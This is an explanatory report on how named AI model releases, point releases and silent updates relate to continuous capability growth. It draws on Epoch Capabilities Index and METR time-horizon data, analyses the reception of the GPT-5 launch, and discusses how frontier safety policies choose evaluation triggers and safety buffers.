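# Named model releases, continuous capability growth and the triggers of AI safety policies

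## Named releases, continuous training and capability thresholds

AI companies present their progress to the public as a series of named models. OpenAI has released GPT-4, GPT-5 and later numbered models, Anthropic's models are called Claude, and Google DeepMind's are called Gemini. A model generation is the set of models that a developer groups under one main name or number. Developers decide where one generation ends and the next begins, as no technical standard does. A flagship launch is the publicised release of a developer's new leading model. A point release is a smaller release that the developer presents as an update to an existing generation, such as 5.2 after 5.1.

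AI systems also change between named releases, because developers keep training them, connect them to new tools and let them spend more computation on each answer. The names give the impression that capability arrives in steps, one per launch. This matters for safety testing as well as public perception. Many developers have published safety policies under which they test models for dangerous abilities, and they need a rule for deciding when a system has changed enough to test again.

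### From training run to product

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Pre-training, the large initial training run, sets these weights. The network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. The software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which can be run as a model.

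In post-training, which comes next, the developer trains the model on worked examples, a kind of fine-tuning, and then usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Jiyan He and colleagues (2026) openly documented such a sequence in *ZGCM-1*, for a small model of 7.39 billion weights. They added a middle stage between pre-training and post-training, and extended the length of text the model could handle from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens over 600 billion tokens of training. They released the weights from all three stages, along with intermediate checkpoints.

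A commercial developer has a similar series of checkpoints and normally sells only one or two of them. The developer chooses which checkpoint gets the name. There can be several candidates for one name, since Google DeepMind's safety framework, as excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the evaluation nonprofit METR, mentions tests on "various candidates of a model version". The developer also chooses the release date, for reasons that can be as much commercial as technical.

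Customers use more than the model's weights. The developer wraps the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents to work with. The developer also sets how much inference compute the model may use while answering, and may later replace the checkpoint but keep the name. For example, the research group Epoch AI lists three dated versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March, May and June 2025.

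This makes it hard to say how capable a given checkpoint is. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared models before and after post-training and found that the gap depends on the task. The best performance attainable after post-training rose consistently with training compute, but scores before post-training often failed to do so across model families. Tests run before post-training can therefore mislead. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a method intended to improve early testing, which runs base-model checkpoints through whole agent tasks so that developers can see which behaviours improve during pre-training.

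### Smooth in what sense?

People who argue about whether AI progress is smooth tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers for the same model. The first is whether capability grows smoothly during training, the second is whether test scores grow smoothly as capability grows, and the third is whether the gains reach the public gradually or in steps.

The usual evidence that training is smooth is the loss, the average error in next-token prediction, which falls along a steady curve. Individual abilities can appear more abruptly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, stay at chance level in smaller models and rise well above it past a certain scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring was often responsible. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based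 Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that pass-or-fail scoring can make a steady rise in the underlying chance of success look like a sudden jump. Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some real discontinuities might exist.

Tasks with many steps show the effect most plainly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The task length at which its success rate falls to s is then about ln(s)/ln(p). Applied to a task of 32 steps:

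| Success per step | Success on the 32-step task | Task length with even odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | about 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 19% | about 14 steps |
| 0.98 | 52% | about 34 steps |

The increase from 0.95 to 0.98 is smaller than the increase from 0.90 to 0.95, but it adds twice as much to the score on the whole task. The same progress would look like a breakthrough on a chart of the middle column and like it was levelling off on a chart of the first.

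The formula assumes that steps are independent, accuracy stays constant and the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested how far real models depart from these assumptions. They gave each model a list of words with number values. In each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its value and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in a model's earlier answers, it made more errors afterwards. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect. The formula p^t therefore gives the rough shape of the curve but does not reliably predict how a particular model will perform.

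The jump is still real. Someone who needs all 32 steps gets little from a model that usually fails at step 20. Similarly, if an attack requires a long chain of correct actions, the success rate for the whole chain is close to what matters for harm, and the per-step rate is mainly useful as an early warning.

Evidence also suggests that some jumps persist when the scoring changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that some smoother measures give too much credit to wrong answers. For example, a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 gets only one token wrong but misses the correct sum, 9724, by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures and still found a turning point at a certain level of pre-training loss. *Random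 Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that results from training runs on addition problems still fell into two separate groups under a continuous error score.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small open models with 154 saved checkpoints per training run. They used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten runs per size that differed in their random starting weights. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability that a model gave to the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of this jump varied from run to run. It came earlier on average in larger models, and some of the smaller ones never made it. The jump coincided with changes in the model's attention heads, the components that pick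 out which earlier tokens matter. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the preceding checkpoint, most of the ability appeared there too.

Since they tracked a probability and not only a pass mark, scoring can't be the whole explanation. But the models were very small and the tasks very simple, and it is unclear how much carries over to something like planning a cyberattack, which takes many skills. Broad measures may still stay smooth because many small jumps, at different times, average out. That is only moderately reassuring for safety, where the worry may be about a single ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that tests of intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the finished model.

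### Two scales for the trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges scores from many benchmarks, or standard test sets, into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty d and its slope a together give the expected score:

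expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the test results, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between ECI values are meaningful. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very good in its field, and that developers can tune models to benchmarks.

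Equal progress can also look gradual on one benchmark and sudden on another because their slopes differ. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of the same difficulty. Going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that rise would take two and a half years on WeirdML and less than a year on ARC-AGI.

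METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time the task takes people. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work unattended for two hours, or that it can do any two-hour office job. METR also says that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The error bars can be very wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, they ran from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out.

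On the ECI, the leading public score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for earlier, non-reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted the faster trend to 13 models that each set a record on release. In its data, the steps between successive records range from 0.3 to 6 points and average about 2, while the 90% interval around a single score is typically 3 to 6 points wide. The public receives the gains in steps, but most steps are small, and the scores are seldom precise enough to establish that a particular step was large. Release dates also do not show when an ability first existed inside a company, so steady and uneven internal progress could produce much the same public record.

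### Thresholds, triggers and the safety buffer

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. Microsoft, for instance, rates a model as high risk if it gives someone with a general science education meaningful help in developing a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. METR found that the policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

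A trigger is an event or measurement that requires a developer to assess a model or report on it. In its December 2025 edition, METR found clauses on evaluation frequency in 9 of 12 published company policies: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. The policies of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA had none. METR also counted nine in its March 2025 edition, with xAI in place of Meta. As of April 2026, METR had listed no newer count.

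The nine policies differ in what triggers an evaluation. In the passages METR quotes, only three companies name a calendar interval. Naver aims to evaluate every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Microsoft repeats a lighter check at least every six months. Anthropic's policy at the time called for evaluation after either six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation gains or a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). Other companies rely on events. Meta tests a first checkpoint, and Amazon tests deployed models again before major updates. Magic, a coding company, chose a score of 50% on a public programming benchmark as its trigger. G42 presumes a model is below the threshold if it scores worse than an outside model known to be safely below it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely more on judgement about whether an update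 has brought a significant gain.

Tests are occasional and safeguards take time, so none of these companies can safely wait until a test shows a model at the threshold. They have to raise the alarm at a lower level of capability. The gap between that level and the threshold is the safety buffer. The formula for how wide it needs to be is an illustration and isn't taken from any company's policy.

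Suppose capability grows at a rate g, assessments are a time D apart, and the response to an alarm takes a time L. In the worst case a model passes one assessment just below the alarm level. By the next assessment it has gained gD, and while the developer responds it gains a further gL. Meanwhile elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, may improve and add an amount e without any change to the weights. So:

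buffer ≥ g(D + L) + e

If g is 14 ECI points a year, the response takes one month and e is zero, a developer that assesses its model every six months needs a buffer of about 8 points, and one that assesses yearly needs about 15. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a developer would have to raise the alarm when its model's horizon is about a third of the dangerous level if it assesses every six months, or about an eighth if it assesses yearly.

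These figures are probably too low. A month is a short response time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among leading developers, puts automated comparisons at a few days, but tests of a model near a threshold can take a couple of weeks before anyone starts on new safeguards. Setting e to zero is also optimistic, because under OpenAI's framework any single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Measurement error would add perhaps 3 points on the ECI. A general index is also only a rough proxy for a specific danger. If a hazardous skill appears as abruptly as the ones in the Pythia runs, there is no steady g to multiply, and more frequent testing helps more than a wider margin.

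If a developer assesses its models only at named launches, its release calendar sets the interval D, however much the models improve in between. The Frontier Model Forum reasonably advises against giving every model the same scrutiny, since incremental improvements usually need less. But the factors it lists for identifying training runs likely to bring a large jump in capability include new algorithms, expected compute, and whether the developer plans the model as a major launch in its most capable product series.

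## How the GPT-5 launch was judged against GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. By then many people expected a model with that name to be a large advance. The forecaster Peter Wildeford recalled in *GPT-5* that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could do some simple reasoning, and GPT-4 did well on a bar exam and was useful to programmers. The numbers also seemed to track scale, since GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 each reportedly used about ten times the effective compute of the one before. By that pattern GPT-5 would need ten times as much as GPT-4.5, and Wildeford doubted that OpenAI would have the hardware for it before the end of the year.

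OpenAI did little to lower expectations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5 "a significant step along the path to AGI", or artificial general intelligence (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025, *Is AI hitting a wall?*, Financial Times). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* listed record scores, including 94.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

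GPT-5 combined a fast model for ordinary questions with a reasoning model for hard ones. A router chose between them for each prompt, according to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025). GPT-5 was the best model available, but only by a small margin. Epoch AI ranked it first of 136 models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 3 points ahead of both OpenAI's June 2025 release and xAI's Grok 4. It led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 by 0.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, but scored 10% to Grok 4's 16% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

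The launch also went badly. The router malfunctioned on the first day, and OpenAI had removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning. Thousands of users signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, and within a week Altman restored it for paying subscribers, as Calcalist reported.

### The argument that progress had slowed

Some of the critics whom Heikkilä and colleagues interviewed made different claims. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, said that GPT-5 had been the icon of the idea that scaling leads to AGI, "and it didn't work". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the moment to the 1980s, when AI failed to repay its investors and the bubble burst. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, saw diminishing returns in models trained only on text but no ceiling for systems that learn from video and other data.

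Cal Newport made the most developed case in *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, a New Yorker article. He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved at almost everything because OpenAI had greatly enlarged pre-training, but that this approach then became less effective. OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, disappointed the company in 2024, and xAI's Grok 3 did not clearly outperform its rivals even though xAI had trained it on 100,000 chips. The companies turned to post-training, which Newport thought improved particular skills, especially those that benchmarks measure. He granted that GPT-5 wrote better code, but he thought the gains had become narrow, like those of a software update. He also quoted Marcus, who had heard few companies say that 2025 models were much more useful to them than 2024 models.

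This argument doesn't depend on GPT-5 being only slightly better than the model before it. It is compatible with rising scores, so a chart of them can't refute it unless the scores cover a wide range of work. Newport predicted steady but gradual advances if the sceptics were right, and Marcus predicted that the whole generative AI market would be worth $50 billion, perhaps $100 billion.

### Two steps of similar size

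New Scientist made a more easily tested claim, that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The newsletter Obsolete, in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, asked the article's writer, Alex Wilkins, which benchmarks he meant, and he named two. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

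These tests had too little room left at the top to show another gain as large as GPT-4's. On MMLU, GPT-4 multiplied the odds of a right answer by about eight. Another eightfold rise would be an equal step on the kind of curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it would have raised the score only from 86% to 98%. On HumanEval, GPT-5 cut the failure rate from 33% to 6.6%, a fivefold reduction that looks smaller on a chart than GPT-4's gain.

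Epoch AI tried to get around this by using different benchmarks for each step. It looked for benchmarks that were widely cited at the time and that the earlier model struggled with, then counted the percentage points gained. It found dramatic improvements in both steps. Where it had no result for the original GPT-4, it used later versions from June 2023 and April 2024, so the figures probably slightly understate GPT-5's gain.

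Epoch AI's comparison uses tests on which the old model did badly and which became prominent before the new one arrived. This selection favours both GPT-4 and GPT-5, because it makes a large gain likely. Epoch AI calls the selection subjective and presents the comparison as a measure of "perceived progress". The comparison is good evidence that GPT-5 would have impressed someone who had last used GPT-4, but it can't show that GPT-4 and GPT-5 were equally large advances.

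METR's time horizon comes closer to a common scale. On METR's original estimates, the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second step looks smaller, but it also took less time. The number of doublings in a step is the base-2 logarithm of the growth, and dividing the months by that number gives the pace:

| Step | Growth | Doublings | Months between releases | Months per doubling |
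|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36-fold | 5.2 | about 33 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25-fold | 4.6 | about 29 | 6.2 |

Both steps therefore imply a doubling roughly every six months, slightly faster than the seven months that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported for the whole period since 2019. These figures show no slowdown, although even Obsolete, while arguing against the idea of a wall, took the smaller percentage gain as a sign of "a relative slowdown".

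The difference between doubling times of 6.4 and 6.2 months is too small to be meaningful. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5's time horizon ran from 68 to 281 minutes, and that range alone is consistent with doubling times from five to eight months.

Later revisions made the second step larger. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more tasks and new testing software, and it lowered the original GPT-4's time horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. That makes the step 61-fold, or a doubling about every five months. METR then found a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by making the fitted curves too shallow. Correcting it cut some of them by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). GPT-5 fell only to about 203 minutes on Epoch AI's current listing, so the pace is nearly the same.

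The new 61-fold figure is not directly comparable with the old 36-fold one. METR did not re-estimate GPT-3, partly because a model that old would have needed significant changes to its scaffold. METR also thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which affects the trend. The revised figures make a slowdown between GPT-4 and GPT-5 less plausible, but they don't show whether progress sped up.

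None of this fully answers Newport's criticism, because METR's tasks are mostly in software, where he accepted that models had improved. Wildeford, who thought GPT-5 was on trend, similarly argued that benchmarks in general favour tasks that a program can check, which are also the tasks where reinforcement learning helps most. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at different levels, which is evidence against the gains being limited to software. But it has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

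### Smaller steps between flagships

Few people in August 2025 were moving to GPT-5 straight from GPT-4. METR's original estimates, as *AI Doubling Rate* reproduces them, show how much OpenAI had already released by then:

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 8.9 |
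| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 1.1 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | 2.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 41 minutes | 1.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 1.5 |

The list has no figure for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but adding one would change little. GPT-5's gain was 25-fold over GPT-4 but only 1.5-fold over o3, or about 1.8-fold on METR's January 2026 estimates. Other measures also put GPT-5 only modestly ahead of its immediate predecessors. It scored 94.6% on AIME 2025, compared with 88.9% for o3. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, it scored 3 points higher than the model OpenAI had released two months earlier, a difference within the measurement error. Its lead over GPT-4 was much larger. Obsolete cites a composite of leading benchmarks on which GPT-4 scored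 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69.

If capability doubles every T months, a release t months after the last one will be 2^(t/T) times as capable on this scale. GPT-5 came 3.7 months after o3, so with a doubling time of 6.2 months the expected multiple is 1.5, which is what METR measured. *The march of AI* (2025), counting from OpenAI's June release, similarly concluded at the time that the update represented about two months of progress because only about two months had passed.

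The same calculation partly supports people who remember GPT-4 as special. A year of growth at that period's pace would have made GPT-4 about 3.7 times as capable as GPT-3.5, while by METR's figures it was 8.9 times as capable. GPT-4 looked like a leap partly because OpenAI released fewer models in those years, but it was also a large improvement over what most people had been using. Anyone who expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 by as much was expecting an unusually large step after a much shorter wait.

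### Which model got the number

OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to an earlier model. Newport recounts reporting by The Information that Altman told employees in the spring of 2024 that Orion would be significantly better than GPT-4, but that by the autumn its results had disappointed the company. Orion improved on earlier models by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Commentators generally identify it with the model released as GPT-4.5. Wildeford passed on a rumour that OpenAI had considered the name GPT-5 for each of GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, and that all of them fell short of what the company wanted. The rumour is consistent with the reporting on Orion.

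Wildeford thought o1 most deserved the name GPT-5, because it introduced a new way of improving models. Obsolete preferred o3, which OpenAI had previewed in December 2024 with gains of more than ten percentage points on some of the hardest tests in mathematics, programming and science. According to the release table, o1 was 7.6 times as capable as GPT-4 on METR's scale, o3 was 17 times as capable, and the model released as GPT-5 was 25 times as capable. Measured from GPT-4 to each of these models, capability doubled every 7.1, 6.1 and 6.2 months respectively. The choice of which release to call GPT-5 therefore affects the size of the generation much more than the pace of growth.

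The name also affected what people thought they were testing. GPT-5 was probably not much larger than GPT-4.5, though Marcus treated it as the test of scaling. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* reports that Epoch AI thought it was no major scale-up, and that its lower price and faster output fit this view. Wildeford guessed from the speed that OpenAI had built it on a model smaller than GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5's reception is weak evidence of what ten times more pre-training would do. Orion is better evidence, and Newport based his argument on it, treating GPT-5 as a package of post-training improvements.

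### Names against other explanations

A clean test of whether names affect people's judgments would show them the same answers under different labels, say "GPT-5" and "o3.1", and ask how much the model had improved. Neither Newport nor Obsolete cites such an experiment, so the claim that the name GPT-5 misled people is based on what commentators said and a few naturally occurring comparisons.

LMArena is a website where people vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Even with the names hidden, GPT-5 came first only slightly ahead of Google's Gemini. Wildeford objects that ordinary voters can't tell a good model from a great one, and the site compares a model with its current rivals rather than with GPT-4. Still, the result suggests that much of the disappointment would have come whatever the model was called, because people were comparing GPT-5 with other very recent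 models.

Performance against the competition also seems to have mattered more than the name in the reception of OpenAI's other releases. Nothing in o3's name indicated a major advance, but its December 2024 preview astonished specialists. GPT-4.5 was numbered as a modest step up from GPT-4, but people still widely saw it as a disappointment because it didn't beat the best models then available.

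The name probably did raise expectations. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told Heikkilä and colleagues that people had expected "something totally new" from GPT-5, and *Notes and updates on GPT-5* attributes the feeling that progress had stalled mostly to expectations inflated by both the name and the hype. Their effects are hard to separate because OpenAI used the number and Altman's promises together, so nobody saw how the public would have received a GPT-5 released without the hype, or a heavily promoted o4.

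The name "GPT-5" also covered very different systems. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, who pointed out that GPT-5 at its highest setting ranked first in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, while at its minimal setting it ranked below GPT-4.1. Users often couldn't tell which system had answered them, and the faulty router made the confusion worse. METR (2025) tested the reasoning version, but Wildeford estimated that about 98% of ChatGPT's users were on the free tier, which he believed did not include extended thinking. Many people who tried GPT-5 and found it ordinary were therefore judging a weaker system than the one in the charts.

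Some of the progress was also less visible because it went into lowering the price. According to Obsolete, processing a million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5. Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton tested GPT-5 on science, web, coding and customer-service tasks and found it mid-tier in performance but quick and cost-effective. When a company uses part of its technical progress to make a model cheaper, the model's top scores improve less, and this would have applied to GPT-5 under any name.

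The reception may have influenced policy. Two days after the launch David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and soon afterwards Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China again. Obsolete and Heikkilä and colleagues both link these events to the belief that AI was slowing down, but the evidence for the link is largely the order in which they happened. Heikkilä and colleagues note that regulating AI was always likely to matter less to Trump than it had to President Biden, so the launch may have given officials a convenient argument for something they already wanted to do.

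### Forecasts before and after the launch

If a launch misleads people, their forecasts should move more than the new evidence justifies, but Wildeford's did not. Before the result was known, he predicted that METR would give GPT-5 a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. He kept his median date for AGI at 2033, but gave up the idea that reinforcement learning might produce extremely fast progress during 2025, since GPT-5 should then have improved much more. He sensibly treated the launch as one more measurement on a trend, but he is a single forecaster who already worked from trends.

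In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. On a panel he joined in August 2025, the month of GPT-5's release, he estimated that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, a stricter version of the usual measure, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most.

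These results count against the view that AI had hit a wall in August 2025. The sceptics' estimate of the market also looks too low, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. *The march of AI*, which had defended the trend, predicted that models would handle tasks that take a person a full working day within two years, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in about six months.

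Todd's scoring does not show that GPT-5's name or reception caused the errors, and he gives other reasons for his own low forecasts. He wasn't sure that the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often settled halfway between it and the older, slower one. He also failed to see that benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

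Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Todd later gave a lower figure for a date a year further off, even though he was more optimistic than most of his panel. Disappointment over GPT-5 could have lowered the panel's forecasts, but the forecasts may also be lower because the panel was a different group of people or, in Todd's case, because he answered in a rush, as he says he did. Testing these explanations would require forecasts from the same people just before and just after the launch.

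Many forecasts made well before GPT-5 were also too slow. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

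## Large gains under small or unchanged version numbers

GPT-5 had a new number but was only slightly better than the model OpenAI had released two months earlier. Several other releases brought large gains with only a point release number or an unchanged name. If names tracked capability, gains would be largest for new leading numbers, smaller for point releases, and smallest for updates that keep the same name. Epoch AI has scored enough releases to test this roughly.

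### Two updates that kept their names

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and a better model under the same name in October. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.4% to 49.0%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches smarter Claude models with computer skills* (2024). On TAU-bench, which tests whether a model can use tools to serve customers, the score rose from 62.6% to 69.2% on retail tasks and, as Data Phoenix reported, from 36% to 46% on airline tasks.

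Anthropic ran both versions in the same scaffold on SWE-bench, so the difference in their scores comes from the model. The scaffold still affected how high the scores were. Anthropic tried several ways for the model to edit files and found that replacing an exact piece of text was the most reliable.

The October version could also operate a computer by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes, which Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* describes as a new function. Anthropic kept the existing model card, as it had kept the name, and added an addendum. Many users began calling the model Claude 3.6, and Anthropic seems to have accepted that the update deserved its own number, since it numbered the next model 3.7.

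The update raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from 130.0 to 134.3. Epoch AI found that non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, a pace at which this four-month gain would have taken more than eight months. However, the 90% interval for the October version is wide, and its lower end is almost exactly 130.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, updated its reasoning model R1 in May 2025 and added only a date to the name, calling it R1-0528. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Upgrades AI Reasoning Model to Rival OpenAI and Google* reported that the company described the change as a "minor version upgrade". The model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 70% to 87.5%, which tripled the odds of a right answer. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 63.5% to 73.3%, according to VentureBeat. DeepSeek kept the same architecture and attributed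 the gains to more computation and better algorithms in post-training.

R1-0528 also used far more inference compute. It averaged 23,000 tokens per AIME question, against 12,000 for the first version, so part of the gain came from thinking for longer. The update looks smaller across many benchmarks. Its ECI rose by 2.3 points in 128 days, about half the frontier trend of 14 points a year. R1-0528 is therefore a good example of a large gain on one test under an unchanged name, but not of a large general gain.

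### Gains by kind of name change

Epoch AI's data set of 1 September 2026 allows a broader comparison because it puts dated versions of the same model on one scale. The table compares successive models released between May 2024 and August 2026 in six product lines: Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, OpenAI's GPT, Gemini Pro, and DeepSeek's V and R series. It leaves out small and specialised models, OpenAI's more expensive "Pro" versions and DeepSeek's trial version of V3.2. It also omits the transition from GPT-4o to GPT-5, when OpenAI used two naming schemes at once. Gains are calculated before rounding.

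| Name change | Release | Date | ECI before and after | Gain | Days since predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Aug 2026 | 149.2, 155.2 | +5.9 | 111 |
| Same name | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sep 2024 | 127.2, 132.7 | +5.5 | 133 |
| Same name | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Oct 2024 | 130.0, 134.3 | +4.3 | 124 |
| Same name | DeepSeek-V3 | Mar 2025 | 133.1, 137.1 | +4.0 | 88 |
| Same name | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 2025 | 143.0, 145.8 | +2.8 | 30 |
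| Same name | DeepSeek-R1 | May 2025 | 139.7, 142.0 | +2.3 | 128 |
| Same name | GPT-4o | Nov 2024 | 129.1, 129.4 | +0.3 | 106 |
| Same name | GPT-4o | Aug 2024 | 128.8, 129.1 | +0.3 | 85 |
| Same name | Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 144.6, 143.0 | −1.6 | 36 |
| Point release | DeepSeek-V3 to V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 137.1, 146.5 | +9.4 | 252 |
| Point release | Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 135.6, 144.6 | +9.0 | 54 |
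| Point release | Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 134.3, 141.8 | +7.5 | 125 |
| Point release | Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 144.4, 150.0 | +5.5 | 111 |
| Point release | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 146.9, 152.2 | +5.2 | 141 |
| Point release | Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 150.0, 155.0 | +5.0 | 73 |
| Point release | Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 142.3, 146.9 | +4.6 | 130 |
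| Point release | GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | Dec 2025 | 149.6, 153.3 | +3.7 | 28 |
| Point release | GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | Mar 2026 | 153.3, 156.5 | +3.2 | 84 |
| Point release | GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | 158.7, 161.1 | +2.4 | 77 |
| Point release | GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Apr 2026 | 156.5, 158.7 | +2.2 | 49 |
| Point release | Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | May 2026 | 155.9, 157.7 | +1.8 | 42 |
| Point release | Gemini 3 to 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 153.1, 154.6 | +1.6 | 93 |
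| Point release | Claude Opus 4 to 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 143.0, 144.4 | +1.4 | 75 |
| Point release | Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | Apr 2026 | 155.0, 155.9 | +1.0 | 70 |
| Point release | GPT-5 to 5.1 | Nov 2025 | 150.0, 149.6 | −0.4 | 98 |
| New number | DeepSeek-V2 to V3 | Dec 2024 | 124.6, 133.1 | +8.5 | 233 |
| New number | Gemini 2.5 to 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 145.8, 153.1 | +7.2 | 166 |
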